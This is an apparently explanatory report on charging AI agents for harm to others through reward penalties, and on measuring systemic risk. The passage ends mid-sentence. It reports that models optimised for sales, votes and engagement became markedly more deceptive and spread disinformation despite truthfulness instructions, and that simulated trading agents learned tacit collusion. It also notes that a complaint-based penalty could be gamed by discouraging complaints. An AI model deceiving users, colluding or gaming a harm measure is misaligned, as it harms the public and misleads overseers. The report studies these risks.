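# Penalising negative externalities in the reward functions of AI agents: how systemic risk is identified, measured, attributed and charged

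## Why an agent's reward leaves out harm to others

An externality penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward to account for harm the agent does to others. It combines the practice of training agents by scoring what they do with an argument economists have made for a century, that whoever causes a harm should pay for it. If harm lowers an agent's score, training should steer the agent away from causing it. Most of the difficulty is in working out how much to subtract and from which agents.

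### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a software agent acts in some environment, observes what happens and acts again. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, sets out the parts. The agent has a policy, which is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed. A reward function, R(s, a), gives a number for taking action a in situation s. Training looks for the policy that makes the expected total as large as possible:

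V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

The E is the average over the possible random outcomes. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Developers use the same methods to train language models, with rewards that come from human ratings or automatic checks of the model's answers.

That total includes only what someone has put into R. For example, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward for a trading agent as the return divided by the volatility of the price. An agent trained on this reward holds smaller positions when prices swing. The formula has no term for how the agent's own selling affects other traders.

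*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known illustration. A designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could penalise knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible harm in advance. A reward that covers one feature of a large environment implicitly values all the other features at zero, so an agent may do major damage for a tiny gain at its task.

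Language models show a similar pattern, except that the harm falls on people rather than a vase. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win customers, voters and social media engagement in simulated settings. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in social media engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Because the settings were simulated, the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real audiences, but their direction is what we would expect from the example of the robot and the vase.

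### Externalities and the Pigouvian tax

Economists call an effect on others an externality when the party causing it leaves it out of its own accounts. Externalities can be good or bad, and this report is about the bad ones. Helbling's (2010) explainer for the International Monetary Fund, *What Are Externalities?*, uses the traditional example of pollution. A factory owner weighs production costs against profit. People living near the smokestack face higher health care costs and a lower quality of life, and local tourism may suffer. The owner's private cost is therefore lower than the cost to society, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner paid the full cost.

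Customers can correct some harms by refusing to buy a product, but this works much less well when the harm falls on other people. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. Such a fault endangers pedestrians as well as the car's buyers. Askell and colleagues expect companies, including AI companies, to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers.

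In 1920, the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters an amount equal to the cost of the harm they do to others. (Pigou did not use the word "externality", as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out; later economists introduced it.) *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models firms that automate the jobs of workers whose wages pay for the firms' own products, gives the modern definition of a Pigouvian tax as a charge per unit equal to the marginal external cost. The marginal cost is the harm from one more unit, which can be very different from the average harm per unit so far. The tax is meant to allow production that is worth more than the harm it does. If a tonne of steel brings in 100 of profit and does 30 of harm, a tax of 30 still leaves the producer a profit of 70.

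According to Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, such a tax works only if a central authority knows the price of the harm fairly accurately and can make the agents pay. Someone who writes an agent's reward function can enforce payment with almost no extra effort, since training applies whatever the function subtracts, but knowing the price is as hard for that person as for any government.

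### The penalty formula

Carried over into a reward function, Pigou's proposal looks like this:

new reward = own reward − λ × harm attributed to the agent

The agent's own reward is what it receives for the task. The attributed harm is the damage to others that has been traced to this agent, measured in the same units as the reward. The penalty weight λ sets how heavily that damage counts, from no effect on the agent's reward at λ = 0 to the same weight as the agent's own gains at λ = 1. Setting λ = 1 is equivalent to Pigou's tax, provided that the attributed harm is the additional harm the action caused.

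Suppose an action is worth 10 to the agent and does harm of 15 to other people. Without a charge for that harm, training favours the action, even though it leaves everyone taken together 5 worse off. With the charge set at λ = 1, the action scores 10 − 15 = −5 and doing nothing scores 0, so training favours doing nothing. The table adds a milder action, also worth 10 to the agent, that does harm of only 4 to others.

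| Action | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | Net effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 10, costs others 15 | 10 | 2.5 | −5 | −35 | −5 |
| Worth 10, costs others 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | −2 | +6 |

At λ = 0.5, the agent still gains from the harmful action. At λ = 3, the charge also deters the milder action, and its net benefit of 6 is lost. Errors in measuring the harm can distort the agent's choice in the same way. If somebody records the harm of 15 as 6, the agent still gains 4 from the harmful action at λ = 1, so it takes it.

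How much an imprecise charge achieves depends on whether the agent can reduce the harmful action by degrees. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms choose how much to automate, and the loss to society grows with the square of the gap between private and social incentives. The first part of any correction therefore brings the largest gain, so an imprecise tax is still worth having. But if the agent can only take the action or not take it, a charge even slightly below its gain has no effect, so an agent that gains 10 from the action will still take it when the charge is 9.9.

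### One bystander, many small harms, and systemic risk

Most of the difficulty is in working out how much harm to attribute to the agent, and this is harder for some kinds of harm than for others. The vase is the easy case because one agent harms one bystander through one action, and the damage would not have happened without that action. The full 15 is therefore attributed to the agent.

Suppose an action is worth 0.10 to an agent and does 0.15 of harm to others, spread over thousands of people. Nobody would notice the harm from one such action, but after a million of them the agents have gained 100,000 and everyone else has lost 150,000. In theory, a charge of 0.15 per action accounts for the harm, but in practice somebody has to notice it first. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces a passage on this from an earlier work, *Beyond the Individual*. According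 to the passage, harm to society typically comes from a practice being widespread or repeated, and it often appears only long after the AI system was in use, when it is hard to connect the harm with its cause.

With systemic risk, the marginal harm of an action can jump suddenly. For example, 100 trading agents might each gain 10 by selling into a falling market. The first 59 sales cost nobody else anything, but at the sixtieth, buyers withdraw and trading seizes up, which costs everyone else 3,000. Charging each of the 60 sales an equal share of that cost would not help much. The charge would be 50 per sale, more than the 10 that a sale earns, so it would also stop the 59 sales that hurt no one.

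The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) trace its history in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They include a much-cited definition by Kaufman and Scott, the risk of breakdowns in an entire system as opposed to breakdowns in its parts. After the 2008 financial crisis, Schwarcz emphasised the chain of losses that one event sets off from institution to institution. Applied to AI agents, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, or a large part of it, stops working because of how its members interact.

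The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly, tying it to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such capabilities. Hacker and colleagues object that, according to decades of research on finance, systemic risk arises from interactions between components rather than from single components. A small model deeply embedded in critical infrastructure could fall below the Act's threshold and still cause widespread failures if it broke down.

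A system can also fail slowly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) contrasts a sudden blackout in an AI-run power grid with the gradual polarisation of a society through social media. It adds that a system can behave badly even when every component behaves well, so an inspector could test each agent alone, pass them all and still miss the danger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies risks that appear, become much harder to manage or change in kind once several agents interact.

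Some of the evidence for this comes from simulated markets. A survey by Aldridge and colleagues describes an experiment by Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino in which reinforcement learning agents traded at prices that responded to their trades. Disturbances faded quickly when there were few agents, but with more agents, prices swung further, the market could absorb less trading, and it took longer to recover from shocks. The agents' rewards took account of their own impact on prices but not of the disturbance that each agent's learning caused for the others. As the survey reports it, the experiment shows conditions worsening as the number of agents grows, which is a weaker result than a sudden jump. Work by Bao and Liu comes closer to showing a sudden jump, because the market's capacity to absorb sales collapsed suddenly when agents with holdings to sell all rushed to trade at once.

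### Serving the operator and serving society

An agent that ignores harm to others may still satisfy its owner, so whether it is badly made depends on whose goals it should serve. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between direct and social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society at large, including the welfare of everyone it affects.

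In one example, a man named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, but political polarisation rises sharply. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he set was narrower than what he wanted. If he learns of it and changes nothing, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is purely social. Engineering the model to serve Mark better will not fix that failure, and he has little incentive to add a penalty term to a model that already does what he wants.

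So the pressure to count harm to others has to come from outside. Korinek and Balwit describe two routes. Society can impose its norms on operators and rely on them to pass the norms on to their AI systems, or it can impose norms on the systems directly. Regulators take the first route when they bill the operator, and the second when they require a penalty in the agent's reward. The direct route helps when operators do not comply with social norms, or when they mean well but have trouble getting their systems to do what they intend.

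Korinek and Balwit do not want to eliminate all externalities, and they prefer taxing a harmful activity to banning it when some amount of it is worth having. A company that improves its product takes customers from a rival, and most societies allow this even though the rival's loss is real. Somebody therefore has to decide which losses belong in the harm term before anyone measures them. Korinek and Balwit expect a society to agree on how to rank some outcomes and to have no settled view on others, but a penalty formula has to assign a number to every outcome.

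### Proposals for such penalties

For about a decade, researchers have discussed penalising agents for side effects. Amodei and colleagues (2016) considered penalising an agent for any change to its environment. They recognised that this was a proxy for the real aim of avoiding negative externalities, because a side effect that everyone likes needs no penalty. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) gave pollution by profit-seeking companies as an example of a side effect. They mentioned adjusting an agent's reward for the impact of its policy, but wrote that how to measure impact "remains a major open question".

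Ng and colleagues cite that review as listing the measurement of social harm among many agents as an open problem, and they offer market mechanisms as a partial answer. The review's own sentence is broader, since it concerns impact in general and does not single out groups of agents, but the problem is real under either description.

The most direct call to change what agents are rewarded for comes from finance. Aldridge and colleagues observe that current trading agents learn to pursue private objectives such as profit or low execution costs, but are not trained to keep markets liquid or stable. They write that future research must build resilience into the reward function itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead proposed charging agents fees on their dealings with others.

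Turning any of this into a working charge takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. The first is to identify the harms that no single agent causes alone, and the second is to measure their risk. Because that measurement describes a group, the next step is to divide the harm among the group's members. This requires a baseline, which describes what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently or done nothing. The next step is to set the charge, or to choose a permit or a hard limit instead. The agents can then be trained on the charge, or billed for it once they are at work. The final step is to check whether they have reduced the harm or only the measured figure.

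## Identifying harms that no single agent causes alone

Designers have to identify a joint harm before they can charge agents for it. Tests of single agents can miss such harms, so designers can instead think through scenarios, simulate many agents together, stress-test a simulated system, or ask the people a real system affects.

### Taxonomies and scenarios

Thinking through scenarios takes fewer resources than the other methods because it needs no software. Darius and colleagues described two systems of interacting agents, a power grid and a welfare service, and worked out step by step how the agents would respond to one another. They added risks from earlier research and sorted the resulting 17 risks into seven categories.

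| Category | An example |
|---|---|
| Communication | Agents develop signals that people cannot read and that fail when conditions change |
| Start-up | An early mistake spreads and becomes permanent |
| Limit (what the system settles into) | Agents copy one another until all of them do the same thing |
| Exit | Agents that distrust the system leave it, and it collapses |
| Coalition-building | Competitors' agents keep prices high without any agreement |
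| Resource management | Agents overuse something they share |
| Complexification | Agents that are safe alone form an unsafe system |

Software agents trade electricity in the power grid for households and suppliers. Minor good news leads a few of them to buy, and the price rises slightly. Other agents follow price trends, so they buy too. The trade press reports the rise, which brings in more buyers. Each purchase makes sense to the agent making it, but together the purchases raise the price until it no longer reflects the cost of generating electricity. A power plant failure, or traders taking their profits, can then make the price fall very quickly.

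Collusion can arise in the same grid without anyone arranging it. One supplier's algorithm raises its price a little. A rival's algorithm matches the increase, and the rival keeps its customers and earns more on each sale. Because the increase was profitable, the first algorithm raises its price again, and consumers end up paying close to what a monopolist would charge.

In both cases, the collective result pushes each agent further in the direction it was already going. Darius and colleagues treat such a loop as a warning sign if nothing in the system counteracts it. A designer can look for these loops in a diagram of the system before anyone builds it. In the electricity market, agents that sell when the price climbs too far above costs would partly counteract the loop.

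In the welfare scenario, agents at different agencies together produce a social scoring system that nobody designed. A government agent first rates a claimant as a likely fraud, partly because of where the claimant lives. Other agencies receive the label "high risk" without the data behind it. Their agents learned from similar records, so they tend to agree, and each agreement looks like independent confirmation. Inspectors then spend more time on such claimants and find more violations, which makes the label seem correct.

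These scenarios are hypothetical. Darius and colleagues know of no multi-agent system in use in welfare administration, and they acknowledge that their list of risks is not comprehensive. A scenario doesn't include the probability or amount of harm, so a designer cannot derive a charge from it, but it can help them choose which interactions to simulate.

### Simulating many agents

It is nearly impossible to tell from real market data how AI traders affect one another, because nobody can observe the same market without them. A simulation lets researchers change one thing and hold everything else fixed. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) therefore built an artificial market modelled on ten large American stocks. One, two or five reinforcement learning agents divided their money between a stock and a safe asset, and each agent's reward was the return on its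 portfolio.

To learn, a trading agent has to explore, which means making trades partly at random to see what happens. Those trades move the price. Other agents are trying to learn from the same price, and they cannot tell this noise from real information or from the effect of their own trades. Gufler and colleagues call this a learning externality.

Researchers isolated the effect of other agents' exploration by training one agent beside traders that already followed the best strategy and another beside agents that were also exploring. They then tested both in the same market, against trained agents that had stopped exploring. With five traders that together held wealth equal to 10 per cent of the stock's market value, the agent trained beside the best-strategy traders ended each period with 2.8 per cent more money than the other. With two traders that together held 1 per cent, the difference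 was only 0.2 per cent and varied widely between stocks.

A second calculation suggests a smaller externality. In the five-trader case, the agents' returns were about 3 percentage points lower than those of perfectly rational traders. Gufler and colleagues attribute about 1 point of that gap to other agents' exploration. Most of the gap arose because the agents had trouble finding the best response even to opponents that had stopped exploring.

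In this experiment, Gufler and colleagues found that AI traders made prices more efficient and helped the market absorb shocks. They did so less well than rational traders would have, and the shortfall grew with the number of agents. So whether these agents harm the market depends on whether we compare them with rational traders or with no extra traders. The survey by Aldridge and colleagues described the result more negatively, as showing that markets deteriorate when more agents join.

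*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), published by the European Central Bank (ECB), summarises experiments on a run on an investment fund from *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues. Several AI investors each decide whether to redeem their shares in a mutual fund. Redeeming early brings a smaller but certain payoff, while staying may bring more later, as Kazinnik explained in an interview, *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025).

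If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever the investors do. If it is strong enough, the fund survives even if everybody redeems. In between, the result depends on what the investors expect one another to do, because each does better to stay if the others stay and to redeem if the others redeem.

The researchers compared two kinds of investor. Some used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates how much each action is worth and updates that estimate after every outcome. Others were large language models, which read a description of the situation and reasoned about it.

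All the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when the economy was strong and they had no good reason to. The study attributes this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too. When the fund defaults, investors that stayed get nothing, and the algorithm lowers the value it assigns to staying. An investor that always redeems then gets no further evidence that staying usually pays.

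The language models never redeemed when the economy was strong. In the middle range, some redeemed and others stayed, even though they were identical and had the same instructions. The researchers read the models' written reasoning and found that the models had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When each model also received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the models' beliefs became more similar and they tended to act alike. Receiving this kind of information made no difference to the Q-learning investors.

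Charging investors for redeeming would be the wrong response to the Q-learning result. A charge might stop the run, but it would also discourage investors from leaving a fund that was bound to fail. When the economy is strong, investors that redeem hurt themselves too, so better training might solve the problem without any charge for harm to others.

Collusion is different because the agents profit from it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simulated traders with private information learned to keep their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. Depending on conditions, they did so through strategies triggered by price movements or through a bias in how they learned. This made prices less efficient. Training the agents to pursue their own profit more skilfully would not solve the problem, so the case for a charge is stronger.

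A mathematical model can also reveal a joint harm. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), institutions decide one by one whether to trade with AI. An institution that stops upgrading while its rivals continue sees its profits shrink, so it keeps upgrading. In this model, the level of adoption that is best for the stability of prices is lower than the level that is best for their efficiency, because AI trading amplifies extreme events by a factor of

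M = 1 / (1 − kφ)

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, and k combines several other features of the market. If k is 0.8, M is 1.25 when a quarter of institutions use AI, 1.67 when half do, 2.5 when three quarters do and 5 when all do. The last quarter to adopt adds ten times as much amplification as the first, even though those institutions use the same technology for the same reasons. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it gives designers a reason to check whether harm grows faster than the number of agents.

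### Stress tests

A system can look safe because nobody has observed it in bad conditions. A stress test imposes those conditions on purpose. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, give a small example with two trading agents that respond to the same public signal, such as a news feed. Each agent's return in a period is

r = μ + βF + √(1 − β²) ε

μ is the average return, F is the shared signal, β is how strongly the agent depends on that signal, and ε is random variation that affects only that agent. A "drawdown" is any period in which the return is below zero. Aldridge and Krawciw report that the chance of both agents having a drawdown at once rises from 39.2 per cent in calm conditions to 79.3 per cent under stress.

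Those two percentages are not discoveries. Aldridge and Krawciw chose them as targets and solved for the values of μ and β that would produce them. A million random draws then confirmed that the arithmetic worked. They also chose each agent's own chance of a drawdown, which accounts for most of the increase:

| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own chance of a drawdown | 60% | 85% |
| Chance that both have one, if they were independent | 36% | 72% |
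| Correlation between their returns | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Chance that both have one, in the simulation | 39.1% | 79.2% |

Even with no shared signal, the joint risk would have doubled from 36 to 72 per cent. Dependence on the signal adds about 3 percentage points in calm conditions and 7 under stress. The simulation illustrates how a shared signal makes losses coincide, but it provides no evidence about how often this happens in real markets.

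Better evidence predates the current generation of AI. Aldridge and Krawciw cite research by Khandani and Lo on August 2007, when one or more large funds had to sell their holdings in a hurry. The sales moved prices, and other funds with similar portfolios lost money although they had no formal connection to the sellers. A stress test of any one fund would have missed this risk unless it included the other funds' sales.

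A firm running a stress test can measure how its own agent responds to a news feed, but it cannot see how many competitors' agents respond to the same one. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that firms disclose which outside news feeds and AI models their agents rely on. A supervisor could then test the agents as a group.

### Reports from affected people

Some harms are discovered only because people complain about them. The best examples involve automated government decisions rather than groups of learning agents, but they show what complaints can and cannot reveal.

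SyRI was a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud and related offences. Its operators used it only in poor neighbourhoods, and other agencies could receive its risk ratings. Darius and colleagues recount that people affected by it reported feeling powerless and like second-class citizens, and that a public campaign demanded its abolition. In Australia, a Royal Commission found that the "Robodebt" welfare scheme was neither fair nor legal. Thousands of Italian teachers objected to an algorithm that assigned them to schools, and some won in court. In each case, the people affected described a harm that the system's own measure of success did not include.

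But a designer who counts complaints will miss many harms. SyRI did not disclose its ratings to the people it rated, so they could not challenge them. Darius and colleagues suggest that people labelled "high risk" may also keep quiet for fear of further scrutiny, or stop applying for benefits. An automated system could then treat the fall in applications as a fall in need. If a penalty depended on the number of complaints, a system could reduce its penalty by discouraging complaints.

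### Exo-feedback

All these methods can miss harm that occurs outside the system under study. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) uses the term exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, for changes that an agent causes outside the domain its designers modelled. These changes may later affect the agent.

In one example, a news recommendation system learns to maximise clicks. Its designers treat the supply of articles as fixed, but editors notice which headlines get recommended and start writing clickbait. In another, a smart thermostat warms a house, which makes other appliances use more electricity and leads the residents to dress differently. The residents' new habits then affect the temperature the thermostat measures.

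This problem is harder than that of the robot and the vase. The robot's sensors could detect the vase, but the recommender's model of the world does not include headline quality, so its reward function cannot refer to it. A simulation with the same boundaries would also miss the effect, because the simulated editors would never change how they write.

The effect can grow with the number of agents. Lambert and colleagues imagine roads on which most cars drive themselves and try to minimise travel time. Together, these cars could crowd out the remaining human drivers and change what counts as normal behaviour on the road, though one self-driving car would be unlikely to do either.

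### Whose losses count

Even after a designer has found a harm, the penalty may omit some of the people harmed because they are absent from the agent's data. Lambert and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle whose sensors monitor only the road surface, which shifts the burden of safety onto pedestrians. A penalty based on the same sensor data cannot include the risk to those pedestrians. Including it would require another source, such as accident reports.

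People who are not yet born are at a further disadvantage because they cannot report anything. Training also usually gives less weight to harms that occur later. Suppose an agent takes one step a day and discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step. A harm of 1,000 then counts as about 26 if it occurs in a year, and as practically nothing if it occurs in ten years. Harm after the end of the training period counts as exactly zero.

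A designer can avoid this by estimating the future harm and subtracting all of it from the agent's reward when the agent acts. Someone still has to make that estimate and decide how much weight to give people who do not exist yet, and data about the agent's behaviour will not determine that weight.

Some people are harmed without knowing it. Aldridge and Krawciw simulated a bank's fraud detector that, after retraining, began to rely on a proxy for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. The overall share of payments it declined stayed the same, and losses to fraud hardly changed. But among legitimate customers in one group, the share whose payments were wrongly declined rose from 11 to 25 per cent, while in the other group it fell to 5 per cent.

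A customer in the first group knows that the bank declined her payment, but she cannot tell that this happens to people like her five times as often as to others. A penalty on the total number of wrongful declines would not help much, because the total barely changed. The designer would have to calculate the harm for each group separately, and so would need to know which groups to look at.

Banks that share fraud data could all make the same mistake. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that one faulty update from a common supplier could lead many banks to decline the same legitimate customers at once. A customer whose card is declined may then find that their other cards do not work either. Each bank would record one wrongful decline, although being unable to pay at all is much worse for the customer than having to switch cards.

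### Harms nobody has listed

A penalty can affect a harm that nobody has thought of only if that harm changes something the penalty measures. Designers can cover more of these harms by charging for outcomes rather than for particular causes. For example, a charge based on how far prices fall covers falls caused by herding, a shared data feed or a mechanism nobody has identified, but it misses harms that do not show up in prices. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising any change to the environment, which requires no list of harms but does require a decision about what would have happened otherwise.

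Lambert and colleagues propose that designers record exo-feedback rather than be expected to predict it. Their "Reward Report" sets out what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, how the system may affect different groups of people, and how the designers will evaluate and maintain it. A change log lets designers add harms they discover once the system is in use. Lambert and colleagues wrote example reports for a film recommender, a game-playing system and a hypothetical self-driving car, but examples cannot show whether such reports reduce harm in practice.

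Adding a newly discovered harm to the reward function changes the agent's behaviour only after further training, and it does not compensate people who have already suffered the harm. Billing the operator could compensate them, if someone can work out how much they lost.

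## Measuring systemic risk

After identifying a joint harm, designers need a number that reflects both how likely a collapse is and how bad it would be. Finance has the most developed measures. Some describe a whole system, and others describe how one member's losses relate to everyone else's.

### Expected loss, value at risk and expected shortfall

Suppose two AI trading agents, A and B, operate in a market with many other traders. Agent A occasionally makes a mistake that costs only its owner money. Agent B holds the same assets as most other traders, so it loses money when they do. The table gives everyone's losses over 100 equally likely days.

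| Kind of day | Days in 100 | A's loss | B's loss | Others' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A makes a mistake | 4 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| The market slides | 3 | 0 | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| The market crashes | 1 | 0 | 25 | 425 | 450 |

The expected loss is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

expected loss = Σ (probability × loss)

The expected loss for the whole market is (4 × 30 + 3 × 90 + 1 × 450) / 100 = 8.4 a day. A market that lost exactly 8.4 every day would have the same expected loss but would never crash. The worst cases are worth looking at separately because recorded losses usually leave out some of the damage, such as the harm to businesses that can no longer borrow, and because many people would pay extra to avoid a disaster. If the figures included everything a crash does to people, expected loss might be enough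 to set a Pigouvian tax.

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a system stays within with a chosen probability τ:

VaR_τ = the smallest x for which P(loss ≤ x) ≥ τ

The market loses nothing on 92 days and loses 30 or less on 96, so its value at risk at the 95 per cent level is 30. It would still be 30 if the crash cost 4,500 instead of 450, because value at risk depends only on where the worst cases begin.

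Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in those worst cases:

ES_τ = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR_u du, for u from τ to 1

At the 95 per cent level, this means averaging the losses on the five worst days: the crash, the three slides and one of A's mistakes. The average is (450 + 270 + 30) / 5 = 150. With a crash of 4,500, the average would be 960.

A regulator can also miss a risk by calculating value at risk separately for each agent. Suppose agents A and B each lose money on only 4 days in 100, so each has a value at risk of zero. Together they lose money on 8 days, and their joint value at risk is 25, but a charge on each agent's own value at risk would raise nothing. Expected shortfall is 24 for A, 20 for B and 29 for the two together. The separate expected shortfalls always add up to at least the joint one.

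### Linking one member to the system

Agent A looks slightly riskier than B on its own expected shortfall, but its losses have nothing to do with the crash. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, use marginal expected shortfall (MES) to pick out members that lose money when the whole system does:

MES_i = E[ loss of member i | the system is in its worst cases ]

On the market's five worst days, A loses an average of 6, B loses 20 and the other traders together lose 124. These losses add up to the market's expected shortfall of 150.

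CoVaR looks in the other direction, from the member to the system. It is the value at risk of the whole system, given that one member is in distress. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, compare this with the system's value at risk when the same member is having a typical day:

ΔCoVaR_i = VaR_τ(system | i in distress) − VaR_τ(system | i in its median state)

Distress is usually defined through the member's own value at risk, but in an example this small it can mean a day on which the agent loses money. The market's 95 per cent value at risk is 30 when A is in distress and 450 when B is. For each agent, it is zero on the days when that agent is not in distress, so ΔCoVaR is 30 for A and 450 for B.

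The direction matters because a member can suffer in every crisis without endangering the others. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm, which will probably do badly in a financial crisis. But most of the variation in its returns is specific to the firm, so we can infer little about the rest of the system from its distress.

Neither measure establishes who caused the harm. The table would look the same whether Agent B started the crash by selling or just owned assets that fell. ΔCoVaR also picks up shocks from the wider economy that affect everyone at once. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore write that it should not guide the setting of systemic taxes. A designer could use it to decide which agents to investigate, but a charge based on it would penalise agents for losing money at the same time as others.

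ΔCoVaR has a property that suits AI agents, which developers can copy easily. A firm cannot lower its measured risk by splitting one large trading agent into 100 identical small ones. One small agent's failure would hardly matter on its own, but the copies tend to fail together, so each has the same ΔCoVaR, in percentage terms, as the original. Multiplying each copy's ΔCoVaR by its size keeps the total from growing a hundredfold.

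Systemic risk tends to build up while markets are calm, because institutions then borrow more and take larger positions. A charge based on current price swings would therefore be lowest just as the risk was growing. To avoid this, Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR from institutions' characteristics, such as size and borrowing. Its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that followed in the 2007–09 crisis.

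SRISK measures how much money a firm would lack in a crisis. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, define a crisis as a fall of more than 10 per cent in the stock market within a month. A firm needs equity, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses, equal to a fraction k of its assets:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − LRMES)

Long-run marginal expected shortfall (LRMES) is the share of its equity value that a firm would lose in a crisis. Suppose a firm has debt of 90 and equity of 10, and k, the required ratio of equity to assets, is 8 per cent. The firm needs equity of 8 and has 10, so it looks safe. If it would lose 40 per cent of its equity in a crisis, its equity would fall to 6 and its assets to 96. It would then need equity of 7.68, so its SRISK, the expected capital shortfall in a crisis, is 1.68.

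The total for the system is the sum of all firms' positive SRISK figures. Brownlees and Engle leave out firms with a surplus because a healthy firm's spare money is unlikely to reach a failing one during a crisis. By this measure, Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were among the largest contributors to systemic risk in early 2005, more than three years before the worst of the financial crisis. SRISK also helped predict which firms would later need capital from the US Federal Reserve.

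A staff note from the Federal Reserve (2020) argues that SRISK is generally too low. The formula averages a firm's surpluses and shortfalls before setting negative results to zero. If a firm would have a surplus of 2 in half of all crises and a shortfall of 2 in the other half, its SRISK is zero, although its average shortfall is 1, counting surpluses as zero.

SRISK also requires a share price, which most AI agents, like some banks, do not have. The Riksbank's *Systemic risk in the Swedish banking system* applies a method, developed for unlisted banks, that relates SRISK to a bank's balance sheet. An equivalent for AI agents would need data on how agents' characteristics relate to past crises, of which there have been few.

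### What a systemic risk measure should satisfy

*An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk* (Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi, 2013) sets five conditions that any systemic risk measure must meet. The measure turns a table of losses, with a row for each member and a column for each scenario, into one number.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If every loss is at least as large, the risk is at least as large |
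| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every loss doubles the risk |
| Preference consistency | Replacing one scenario's pattern of losses with a preferred pattern never raises the risk, whatever happens in other scenarios |
| Convexity | A blend of two systems is no riskier than the weighted average of their risks |
| Normalisation | If each of n members is certain to lose 1, the risk is n |

Chen and colleagues proved that every measure meeting these conditions works in two steps. An aggregation function Λ first combines all the members' losses within each scenario, and an ordinary risk measure ρ₀, such as expected shortfall, then combines the scenarios:

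ρ(X) = ρ₀( Λ(X₁), Λ(X₂), …, Λ(X_m) )

The choice of Λ is partly a moral one. If one trader gains 100 and another loses 100, adding the results gives zero, while counting only losses gives 100. Adding makes sense for an investor who owns both, but a regulator usually cannot take the first trader's gain and give it to the second.

Both versions give the same result whether one member loses 100 or ten members lose 10 each. Other choices of Λ can give different results for the two cases. For example, a measure for the shared fraud detectors described earlier could count five declined cards as worse when they all belong to one customer.

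Positive homogeneity is hard to accept for systems with a breaking point. A power grid with a reserve of 10 can absorb a loss of 8 but not a loss of 16, so doubling the loss more than doubles the harm. Chen and colleagues note that a model of chains of unpaid debts violates positive homogeneity once firms cannot pay more than they owe. The two-step structure still holds if a designer drops this condition and keeps convexity.

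The axiomatic framework adds up the damage and then measures it. *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets* (2015) also covers measures that find the least money that would make the system safe if each member received its share before the damage was added up. The order can matter, since a small sum given to the right member might prevent a chain of defaults. But Overbeck and Schindler (2021), in *Scalar systemic risk measures and Aumann-Shapley allocations*, found that in most relevant cases these measures also fit the axiomatic framework.

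### Agents that share a model

The financial measures rely on decades of market data. For AI agents, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) starts instead from what each agent can do. An agent's reach is how much harm of a given type it could cause by using its permissions fully. For a payments agent, this might be the most money it can transfer. A designer can determine reach from the agent's settings before any accident occurs.

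Controls such as human review and the ability to reverse a payment offset some of that reach. For harms that people can undo, Nagaraj and Lee calculate the difference:

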